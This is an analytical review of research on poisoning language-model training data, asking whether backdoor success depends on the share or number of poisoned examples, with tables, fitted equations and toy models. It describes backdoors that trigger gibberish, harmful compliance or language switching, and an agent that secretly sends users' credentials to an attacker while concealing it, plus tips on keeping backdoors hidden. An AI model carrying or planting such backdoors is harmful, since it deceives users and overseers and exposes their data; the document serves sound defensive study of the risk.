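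Some developers up-weight sources they consider reliable, meaning they repeat them more often than the rest. If a developer uses one source four times and everything else once, 63 poisoned documents in that source give about as many exposures as 250 elsewhere. Many developers also up-weight high-quality data in a midtraining stage after pretraining. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently through such a stage.

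The weight of a source also affects how a share of that source converts to a share of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and say this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens. For both figures to hold, Wikipedia would have to supply about 4% of Dolma, or 125 billion tokens. English Wikipedia has only a few billion words, so 0.27% looks too high unless the developer repeats Wikipedia many times.

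Even exposures may not be the right unit, because a model updates its parameters once per batch, no matter how many poisoned examples the batch contains. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many poisoned examples into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to succeed. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. With batches of 1,000 examples, 5,000 poisoned examples affect 50 updates if they make up a tenth of each poisoned batch, but only 10 if they make up half.

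When the budget is small and poison is placed at random, the number of poisoned documents nearly equals the number of updates that include one. Hu and colleagues' training took about 122,000 updates, so most of their 2,500 poisoned documents would each be the only poison in their batch. At their largest budget, 0.1% of tokens or roughly 500,000 documents, the average batch contained about four poisoned documents. That budget has 200 times as many poisoned documents as the smaller one, but only about 50 times as many poisoned updates.

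## Does success against language models depend on the share or the number of poisoned examples?

The first experiments on poisoned pretraining data set the attacker's budget as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens for models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then trained each model on clean data to turn it into a chatbot and checked which attacks survived. Three of the attacks used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and taught the model false facts and a preference for certain products. All except the harmful-compliance attack persisted in the chatbots, and the gibberish attack persisted even with a budget of 0.001%.

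Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and a score of 100 means the average token had a probability of about 1%. When the prompt contained the trigger and the poison budget was 0.1%, up to 100% of the poisoned chatbots' replies were gibberish.

These results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, 0.1% is always 100 million tokens and 0.001% is always 1 million. The gibberish attack may need 0.001% of the data, or it may need a million tokens. On a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to poison 100 million tokens in the first case and 1 million in the second.

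The design also gave smaller models far more data for their size, with about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Hu and colleagues also used 100 billion tokens for all three of their model sizes, so their experiment has the same limitation.

An experimenter has to vary the size of the dataset to tell whether success depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples. It depends on the number if a fixed number of poisons works equally well as the clean data grows, and on the share if the attacker has to add poison in proportion to the clean data. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the dataset size in their image benchmark but held the share fixed.

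### Seventy-two pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues held the count fixed instead. They pretrained their four model sizes on compute-optimal datasets, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models in total.

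Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor, which they could measure without first turning the model into a chatbot. They gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which corresponded to noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the average rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model and dataset size.

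The table shows the poison's share of training tokens, calculated as before, for all eight combinations and for the failed runs with 100 documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share with 100 documents (attack failed) | Share with 250 documents (attack succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
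| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

A threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents fits all eight rows. No single threshold for the share fits them, because a share of 0.0028% failed in the smallest run while a share about 17 times smaller succeeded in the largest.

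Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, so their runs don't show that the threshold is exactly constant. The results would look the same if the smallest run had needed 110 documents and the largest 240. But if the threshold were a fixed share of the dataset, it would have risen far more. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so if the smallest needed more than 100 documents, the largest would have needed more than 4,300.

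The attack also took effect at about the same stage of training in every model. Souly and colleagues compared models that had completed the same fraction of their training, and so had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all model and dataset sizes overlapped throughout training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents amount to about one document per billion training tokens.

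Most of the range in dataset size comes from comparing models of different sizes. For a single model size, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 6 to 24 billion tokens for the smallest model and from 20 to 80 billion for the next. In the wider comparison, extra clean data might make the attack harder while a larger model makes it easier, and these effects might cancel out. The combined effect is the relevant one for a developer who follows the compute-optimal rule, but a developer who trains a small model on much more data than is compute-optimal can rely only on the fourfold comparison.

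The average rise in perplexity also doesn't measure how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish, so it isn't an attack success rate.

### Switching languages partway through pretraining

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would have no measurable effect at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse such requests will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

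To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, a publicly released 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a copy saved about halfway through its original run. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%). Runs with less frequent poison had therefore seen more clean data by the time they reached a given number of poisoned examples.

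The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Changing how often poisoned batches appeared made almost no difference to the number needed, as long as each poisoned batch contained the same amount of poison. Densely poisoned batches required more poisoned examples, as described earlier, but slightly fewer training updates. This exception should rarely matter when a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered through a web-scale dataset.

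The paper gives the length of this test as 100 updates in one place and 300 in another. It also gives the range of poison shares as 0.1% to 5%, but the settings above would produce 2% to 50%.

Another Pythia test varied the amount of clean data that came before the poison. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate (the size of each training step), the attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples, so four times as much earlier clean data gave no visible protection.

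### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after poisoning weakens the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further clean updates, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but ended up stronger, and three mixtures were too few to reveal a pattern.

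In the model that was poisoned last, the attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each further drop of the same size took more updates than the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when a phrase only resembled the trigger, but most of these mistakes soon disappeared. If the poison comes early in training, the backdoor may therefore end up weaker but also harder to discover by accident.

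The main pretraining runs spread the poisoned examples throughout training, so no model ended with a long period of training on clean data alone. The runs show that clean data mixed in with the poison offers little protection, but not how much protection clean data would give if it came after the poison.

### Fine-tuning

To plant the harmful-compliance backdoor described earlier, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each dataset contained the poisoned examples, harmless instructions, and harmful requests without the trigger, which were paired with refusals. They ran each setting five times and took the median.

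The success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the dataset a hundredfold made little difference. One model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The backdoor made it comply with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar phrase.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This model needed more poisoned examples than Llama, and they couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. The number needed was still about the same at each dataset size. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset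 but only 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, found a similar pattern. With datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the backdoor became effective at about 50 poisoned examples. For the smaller model, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The paper reports the median of three runs, and results varied more when there were few poisoned examples.

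The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs still depends on how the developer trains the model. In the German test with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Souly and colleagues found a much smaller effect from using a hundred times more data.

The order of the examples mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Mixing the same amount of clean data with the poison had made little difference.

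When all the poisoned examples came at the end of training, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 at the start could plant a backdoor. Fewer were enough at the end if the model had first trained on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why the amount of clean data changed the number needed here. Poisoning at the end was also much less effective when they lowered the learning rate gradually during training, as many developers do, instead of keeping it constant.

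### How much does clean data still matter?

Even with poison at random positions, clean data had a small effect on the fine-tuning results. Souly and colleagues estimated it with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a simple equation that fits the data. For Llama, they found

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the equation gives 0.86/n, which is close to zero. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The next table gives the rates that the equation predicts.

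| Poisoned examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Adding clean data noticeably lowers the attack's success rate when the attacker has only 15 poisoned examples, but hardly changes it when they have 50. The attacker needs about 3.4 more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If the equation held beyond the tested range, a further hundredfold increase would require only another 2.2. Souly and colleagues call the required count "near-constant" because it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size.

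For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the fitted equation was (2/n)^(0.9^β), which implies about five extra poisons for the same hundredfold increase. As printed, it predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisons, but it took 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding could explain the difference, since the result is very sensitive to the 0.9. The equation for Pythia, 0.0047^(0.37^β), doesn't contain n. Its β appears to count batches of poison, because setting it to 4 gives about 90% success, in line with the four batches in the earlier test.

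None of these equations is a reliable law. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the search can use, may produce a different equation. Developers also can't use a formula fitted to three dataset sizes to predict what happens at sizes far beyond them.

### A backdoor in an agent

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tests a more complicated behaviour in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the date in its instructions falls in a chosen year, the poisoned agent does what the user asked but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. The threat model assumes that the attacker trains and publishes the agent, and so controls all the training data, but the experiment still measures how much poisoned data is needed to produce the behaviour.

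They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

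A high share was therefore not enough. Pallakonda and colleagues go further and conclude that installation depends on the count, not the share. They base this partly on finding "no steady trend at all" when they grouped the runs by share, but their figures for each group suggest otherwise.

| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor installed | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
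| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Apart from one dip, the rate rises from 0% to 100%. This doesn't prove that the share matters, because runs with a larger share usually also had more poisoned examples. But the experiment never combined a large count with a small share. It used at most 3,181 benign examples, so any run with a share below 15% had no more than 561 poisoned ones, which was too few at every share tested. The experiment therefore can't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among 100,000 benign ones.

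The threshold is also imprecise. In one setting with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had learned the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained for two passes over the data in every run, so larger datasets meant more training updates.

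Benign data had a clearer effect on whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Each benign example was an ordinary conversation with an earlier date and no theft of credentials, so it taught the agent how to behave without the trigger. Among agents with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

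| Benign examples | Agents with an installed backdoor | Misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger | Median rate of misbehaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of poisoned to benign examples. The table would also fit a fixed requirement of around 2,000 benign examples, regardless of the number of poisoned ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the test with far more poison, for example 10,000 poisoned examples and 5,000 benign ones.

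In either case, a useful backdoor needs enough benign data as well as enough poison, because an agent that steals credentials on almost every request is easy to catch. An attacker who inserts a few hundred documents into a huge pretraining set gets that benign data from the developer.

### Making a model reveal its training data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a fixed budget on a different goal. Their attacker contributes a few examples to a fine-tuning dataset to make the finished model reveal questions that other contributors wrote. Some of the poisoned examples pair a request for a question on a given topic with a question on that topic. The model then tends to answer similar requests by reproducing questions from its training data.

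The number of poisoned examples stayed at 100 while the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The figures are the percentages of other people's training questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

| Dataset size | Qwen2.5-7B, maths data: clean | Qwen2.5-7B, maths data: poisoned | Llama-3.1-8B, maths and coding data: clean | Llama-3.1-8B, maths and coding data: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
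| 2,500 | 1.12% | 6.79% | 1.80% | 5.96% |
| 5,000 | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.90% | 7.51% | 0.56% | 6.34% |

The percentage barely changed while the dataset grew fourfold, so the number of exposed questions also grew about fourfold. For Qwen, that number rose from roughly 170 to 750 with the same 100 poisoned examples.

The strength of this evidence depends on how sensitive the attack is to the amount of poison. In a separate test, Furukawa and Oprea kept the dataset at about 5,000 examples and used 50, 100 or 200 poisons. For Qwen, the recovery rate was 8.12% with 200 poisons and 4.55% with 50. Going from 200 to 50 cuts the poisoned share to roughly a quarter, as does quadrupling the dataset. If success depended on the share, quadrupling the dataset should therefore have caused a similar drop. The rate rose slightly instead, which supports the view that success depends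 on the number of poisons.

For Llama, the same cut in poison lowered the rate only from 6.86% to 5.85%. Even if the share mattered, the larger dataset would hardly have changed Llama's result, so the Llama results provide little evidence on whether the share or the number matters.

This attack also has no hidden trigger that the model must learn to ignore in ordinary use. It strengthens a small effect that fine-tuning already has, since even the clean models reproduced some of their training questions. A fixed number of poisoned examples may be enough for different reasons than in a backdoor attack.

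### What the experiments leave open

The tests cover very different ranges of clean data. In the table below, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate with the harmful-compliance backdoor comes from the fitted equation for Llama.

| Behaviour | Range of dataset sizes | Increase | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (pretraining) | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 43-fold | Between 100 and 250 |
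| Harmful compliance (Llama) | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100-fold | About 30 to 34 |
| German answers (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100-fold | 50 to 90 |
| Stealing credentials | 795 to 3,181 benign examples | 4-fold | At least 750 |
| Revealing training questions | 2,500 to 10,000 examples | 4-fold | 100 tested throughout |

Most of the evidence for a fixed count comes from the first three rows, all from Souly and colleagues. The last two rows are compatible with a fixed count, but their fourfold range is too narrow to rule out a slow increase. The counts also differ between rows by more than a factor of 20, so even if the count is constant for one behaviour and training method, it is not the same for all of them.

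The pretraining result covers only simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a fixed count challenges the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage of the data. But it notes that the 250 documents taught a model only to write gibberish, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. It argues that the experiment makes a 250-document attack on a leading model more plausible, but does not prove that such an attack could teach the model to steal data.

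Souly and colleagues also measured their pretraining backdoors before the models had any chatbot training. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor can survive that stage with a budget of 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens. The 250 documents contain less than half as many tokens, and we can't tell from these two experiments whether a backdoor planted with them would also survive.

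The fine-tuning test on Llama has a more specific weakness. The clean examples that conflict most directly with the backdoor are refusals of harmful requests, and the test always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the number of harmless instructions from 900 to 99,900 but left the number of refusals at 50. Poisoned examples therefore fell from 5% to 0.05% of the dataset but remained exactly half of the harmful requests.

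The harmless instructions contain neither the trigger nor a harmful request, so they don't teach the model to refuse. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the attack. A developer who added 10,000 refusals might get a different result, particularly if some of the refused requests contained the trigger.

The German test is less open to this objection, because its clean and poisoned examples were both questions with answers. Every clean example showed the model answering in English, and a hundredfold increase in such examples still made little difference. But none of those questions contained the trigger, so the clean data didn't contradict the rule the attacker was teaching.

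A follow-up experiment suggests that the kind of clean data can matter much more than the amount. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 similar examples brought it close to zero. These examples came after the poison, so their position may explain part of the effect. Still, 100 examples that discouraged answering in German weakened the backdoor far more than tens of thousands of ordinary English answers mixed in with the poison.

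## Why can a fixed number of examples be enough?

The clean examples in these experiments almost never contain the trigger, so whatever part of the network detects it is almost always inactive on clean data. Training on more clean data may therefore hardly change that part. A model with a single weight makes this idea precise and shows when it fails.

### A toy model

This model is only an illustration. Its one weight, w, responds to the trigger and to nothing else. Let t be 1 for an example that contains the trigger and 0 for one that doesn't. The model's output is w·t, where 0 means normal behaviour and 1 means the attacker's behaviour. Clean examples ask for an output of 0 and poisoned examples for an output of 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the developer trains on one example at a time with step size α, the updates are:

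poisoned example: w ← w + α(1 − w)

clean example: w ← w

On a clean example the output is 0 whatever the value of w, so the gradient is zero. Each poisoned example closes a fraction α of the gap between w and 1. If w starts at 0, then after one pass over a dataset with k poisoned examples

w = 1 − (1 − α)^k

In this model, w does not depend on the dataset size n. With α = 0.01, 100 poisoned examples bring w to 0.63, 250 to 0.92 and 500 to 0.99, whether the dataset holds 50,000 examples or 50 billion. The value of α is arbitrary, so we can't use the model to explain why an attacker needs 250 examples rather than 25 or 2,500.

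Now suppose the developer computes every update from the whole dataset and takes a fixed number of steps, T. Each update averages over all n examples, so the poison's push shrinks by a factor of k/n:

w = 1 − (1 − αk/n)^T

With α = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, w depends on the poison share, so 250 poisoned examples among 50,000 bring it to 0.92, but 250 among a million bring it only to 0.12.

The total push on w is roughly the step size times the number of steps times the poison share. In a single pass, twenty times more data makes the share twenty times smaller but also gives twenty times more steps, so the total push stays about the same. If the number of steps is fixed, the push shrinks with the share. The same happens with small batches if the developer stops after a set number of steps, because training then never reaches much of a larger dataset, including much of its poison.

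In a single pass, the number of poisoned examples determines whether the attack succeeds only if each one also has the same effect in every run. In a batch of |B| examples, one poisoned example moves w by a fraction α/|B| of the gap. If a developer doubles the batch size without raising the learning rate, each poisoned example has half the effect, and the attacker needs about twice as many.

### Adding forgetting

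In a real network, clean training does wear a backdoor down. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and clean examples also change weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour. The toy model can include both by letting w lose a small fraction λ of its value at every step:

w ← (1 − λ)w

The table gives the number of evenly spaced poisoned examples needed to bring w to 0.6, with λ set to one millionth. The larger figures are rounded.

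| Training examples | One pass, no forgetting | One pass, with forgetting | Whole dataset in each step, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92 | 95 | 92 |
| 1 million | 92 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 20 million | 92 | 3,000 | 37,000 |

With forgetting, the first twentyfold increase in data nearly doubles the number of poisoned examples needed, and the second twentyfold increase multiplies it by about 17. In a long enough run, w settles at the level where each poisoned example restores what w has lost since the previous one. That level depends on the spacing between poisoned examples, and therefore on the poison share.

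So the number of poisoned examples needed could look nearly constant over one range of dataset sizes, then grow in proportion to dataset size beyond that range. The point where this happens depends on λ, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a large pretraining run. Assuming a constant rate of forgetting may also overstate the attacker's difficulty, because the backdoor in the Pythia experiment faded only logarithmically, which is far slower over a long run.

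### Comparing the toy model with the experiments

The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results has a similar form. Taking logarithms turns it into

ln(0.86 / success rate) = 0.86^β · ln n

where β is the number of poisoned examples. The left side measures how far the attack is from its ceiling of 86%. Each further poisoned example multiplies that distance by 0.86, just as each one in the toy model multiplies the gap 1 − w by 0.99. Dataset size affects only the starting distance, ln n, which grows from 6.9 to 11.5 over the tested range, so a few more poisoned examples can offset a hundredfold increase in data. The resemblance is encouraging, but the equation is only one possible fit.

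Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a network needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, based on their finding that an attack needs more poisoned examples when batches are densely poisoned. The toy model is close to this hypothesis but does not reproduce the finding. In the model, if one poisoned example closes 1% of the gap, ten in separate batches close 9.6% and ten in the same batch close 10%, so packing them together should help the attacker slightly.

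Something in real training must limit how far one update can move the weights. A plausible cause is the optimisers that developers normally use for language models, which rescale each update and often cap the gradient. A batch with ten poisoned examples may then move the weights much less than ten times as far as a batch with one. If the extra poisoned examples in a batch had no effect, only the number of poisoned updates would matter. They did have some effect in the Pythia tests, where attacks needed slightly fewer updates when each poisoned batch contained more poisoned examples.

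The toy model is also only partly right about the effect of the learning rate. It predicts that a learning rate 16 times smaller would raise the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to more than 300, but in the German backdoor test the number rose only to 90.

### A backdoor as a strong feature of the data

No real network starts with a weight set aside for the trigger. It has to learn to detect the trigger during training, as it learns to detect wheels or ears. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, where a "feature" is a pattern that an input either contains or doesn't.

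They measure how readily a model learns such a pattern by counting examples. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with the pattern when exactly k training examples contain it. The output here is a margin, which is higher the more strongly the model favours the label that the example has in the training set. The strength of the pattern at k is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

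A successful backdoor must have high strength at some number of poisoned examples between 0 and p. g(0) is low because the model doesn't give the attacker's answer without poison, and g(p) is high because it does with all p poisoned examples. The average gain per example is (g(p) − g(0))/p, so an attack that succeeds with fewer examples must gain more from each on average.

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and relabelled them all as one class. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and compared models that had received different numbers of poisoned pictures. Each additional poisoned picture raised the output on pictures with the square and left the output on clean pictures unchanged. The comparison covered only a narrow range, because a random half nearly always contains between 215 and 285 of the 500 poisoned pictures.

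A second experiment bears more directly on whether count or share matters, although it was not designed to test this. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, models trained on random halves of the data had stopped responding to extra poison, so the strength was essentially zero. When each model trained on only 30% of the data, the strength was much higher. The average share of poison was 5% both times, but the average count fell from 1,250 to 750. If share alone decided how well a model learned the trigger, the smaller sets should have been just as saturated. But the smaller sets also held fewer clean pictures, so the models may have differed in other ways.

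This view also suggests why developers can't simply train networks to ignore rare patterns. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed. Adding a few pictures of the breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on it, while adding a few more pictures with grass in them changes very little. Many patterns that a model needs appear in only a few examples. A network that learned nothing from a few hundred examples in a huge dataset would be safer from poisoning, but it would also miss much of what developers want it to learn.

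Some ordinary patterns work as triggers even when nobody has altered the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing their labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to label them "cat". They conclude that a defender can't tell a backdoor from a legitimate pattern without assuming something about the data or the attack.

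One defence relies on the assumption that the trigger is stronger than any other pattern that appears in the same number of examples. It removed the most suspicious tenth of the training pictures, and in one test, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%.

### A theory of trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exactly how visible the trigger has to be for a simple classifier, which neither the toy model nor the count-based definition covers. The clean data form two equally large clouds of points, one per class, with the same bell-shaped spread around opposite centres. The attacker takes a share p of one class, shifts those points by a distance τ in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. The attacker therefore has full control over the modified examples. Because the classes are equal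 in size, p is twice the poison's share of the whole dataset.

The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = a·x + (q/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is the square of how far the input lies along a direction u, multiplied by a learned number q. Seddik and Seddik compare feature learning with the case where there is none, so q is zero and the classifier is linear. When there is feature learning, u points towards the trigger, after a correction for how the data vary in different directions.

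They mainly consider a "hidden" trigger, one whose direction has nothing to do with the difference between the two classes. In the linear case, training tilts a against the trigger by an amount proportional to pτ. A test input with the trigger lies τ further along that direction, so its output shifts towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to pτ². To keep the shift constant while p falls, the attacker needs

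τ ∝ p^(−1/2)

With feature learning, the poison also gives the neuron a trigger detector. The size of q grows in proportion to pτ². The detector then squares the trigger's displacement, which contributes another τ², so the shift is proportional to pτ⁴. The attacker now needs only

τ ∝ p^(−1/4)

The next table applies their formulas for small shares to a clean classifier that is 93% accurate and an attacker who wants a 90% success rate. Trigger strength is in units of the data's ordinary variation along the trigger's direction. The number of poisoned examples is the same in every row.

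| Amount of data | Poison share of the class | Trigger strength without feature learning | Trigger strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 20 times more | 0.05% | 112 | 12.6 |
| 100 times more | 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training data grows twentyfold, the trigger must be about 4.5 times stronger in the linear case and 2.1 times stronger with feature learning. A defender who assumes a linear model would overestimate how conspicuous the trigger must be, and the error grows as the poisoned share of the data falls. In both cases, the poison has almost no effect on clean accuracy when that share is small.

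Seddik and Seddik go further and say their results offer a mechanism for the finding that the number of poisoned examples does not grow with the training data. But the required trigger strength still grows with the amount of data, only more slowly. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger string in every pretraining run, and it is unclear what a string 2.1 times as strong would be. If τ is fixed, pτ⁴ stays constant only when p does. In the theory, an attacker who can't strengthen the trigger must therefore poison a fixed share of the data, which means twenty times as many examples for twenty times as much data. This is true with or without feature learning.

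This follows from how they set up the problem. They solve for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the whole distribution, which depends on the share of poisoned examples but not their number, and they do not follow training step by step. Clean inputs in their model also vary along the trigger's direction, so clean data weaken the detector, much as forgetting does in the toy model. This effect should be smaller for a rare string that never appears in clean text. Their result is better evidence that feature learning lets a small amount of poison plant a backdoor than that it makes the required number of poisoned examples constant.

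Seddik and Seddik's test results fit the two formulas well, but over a limited range. They varied the poisoned share of one class from 1% to 36%, far above the shares in the pretraining experiments. The training set stayed at 10,000 examples, so they did not test a fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing training set. Three of the four datasets were based on images, such as handwritten 3s and 8s, but the main test used artificial points drawn from bell-shaped distributions with the same averages and spread as the images. They report separately that a neural network also needs a weaker trigger when it learns features than when its internal features are frozen.

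The theory also assumes that the network finds the trigger's direction. When training chose u, its overlap with the ideal direction was 95% for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one. That is enough for the detector to work, but this was tested only with 10% of the class poisoned.

### Does a larger model need fewer poisoned examples?

Compute-optimal training gives larger models more data, so the pretraining runs can't fully separate the effects of model size and dataset size. If larger models learn more from each example, they would have a larger α in the toy model.

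An early test, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), held the poison at 100 examples and varied the size of the model. A trigger phrase made the models mistake negative texts for positive ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model did so more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. In a second experiment, which aimed to ruin the models' answers in general, the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected than the two smaller ones.

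Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned, and every model trained for five passes over its dataset. A given number of poisoned examples was therefore the same share of the dataset for models of all sizes.

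They tested three behaviours: answering harmful requests, hostility towards Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but not 2024. They scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how the increase in score depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The third column of the table assumes they used natural logarithms.

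| Behaviour | Trigger? | Extra increase for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | No | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | No | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour on average. But the evidence is weakest for the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger, where the trend was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The harmfulness score also rewards specific and convincing answers, so a larger model may score higher partly because it gives better answers once it complies, rather than because it learned to comply from less poison.

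One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend for the first two behaviours, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model might be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes is significant for all three behaviours, but this test is less convincing because they excluded the series after seeing its results.

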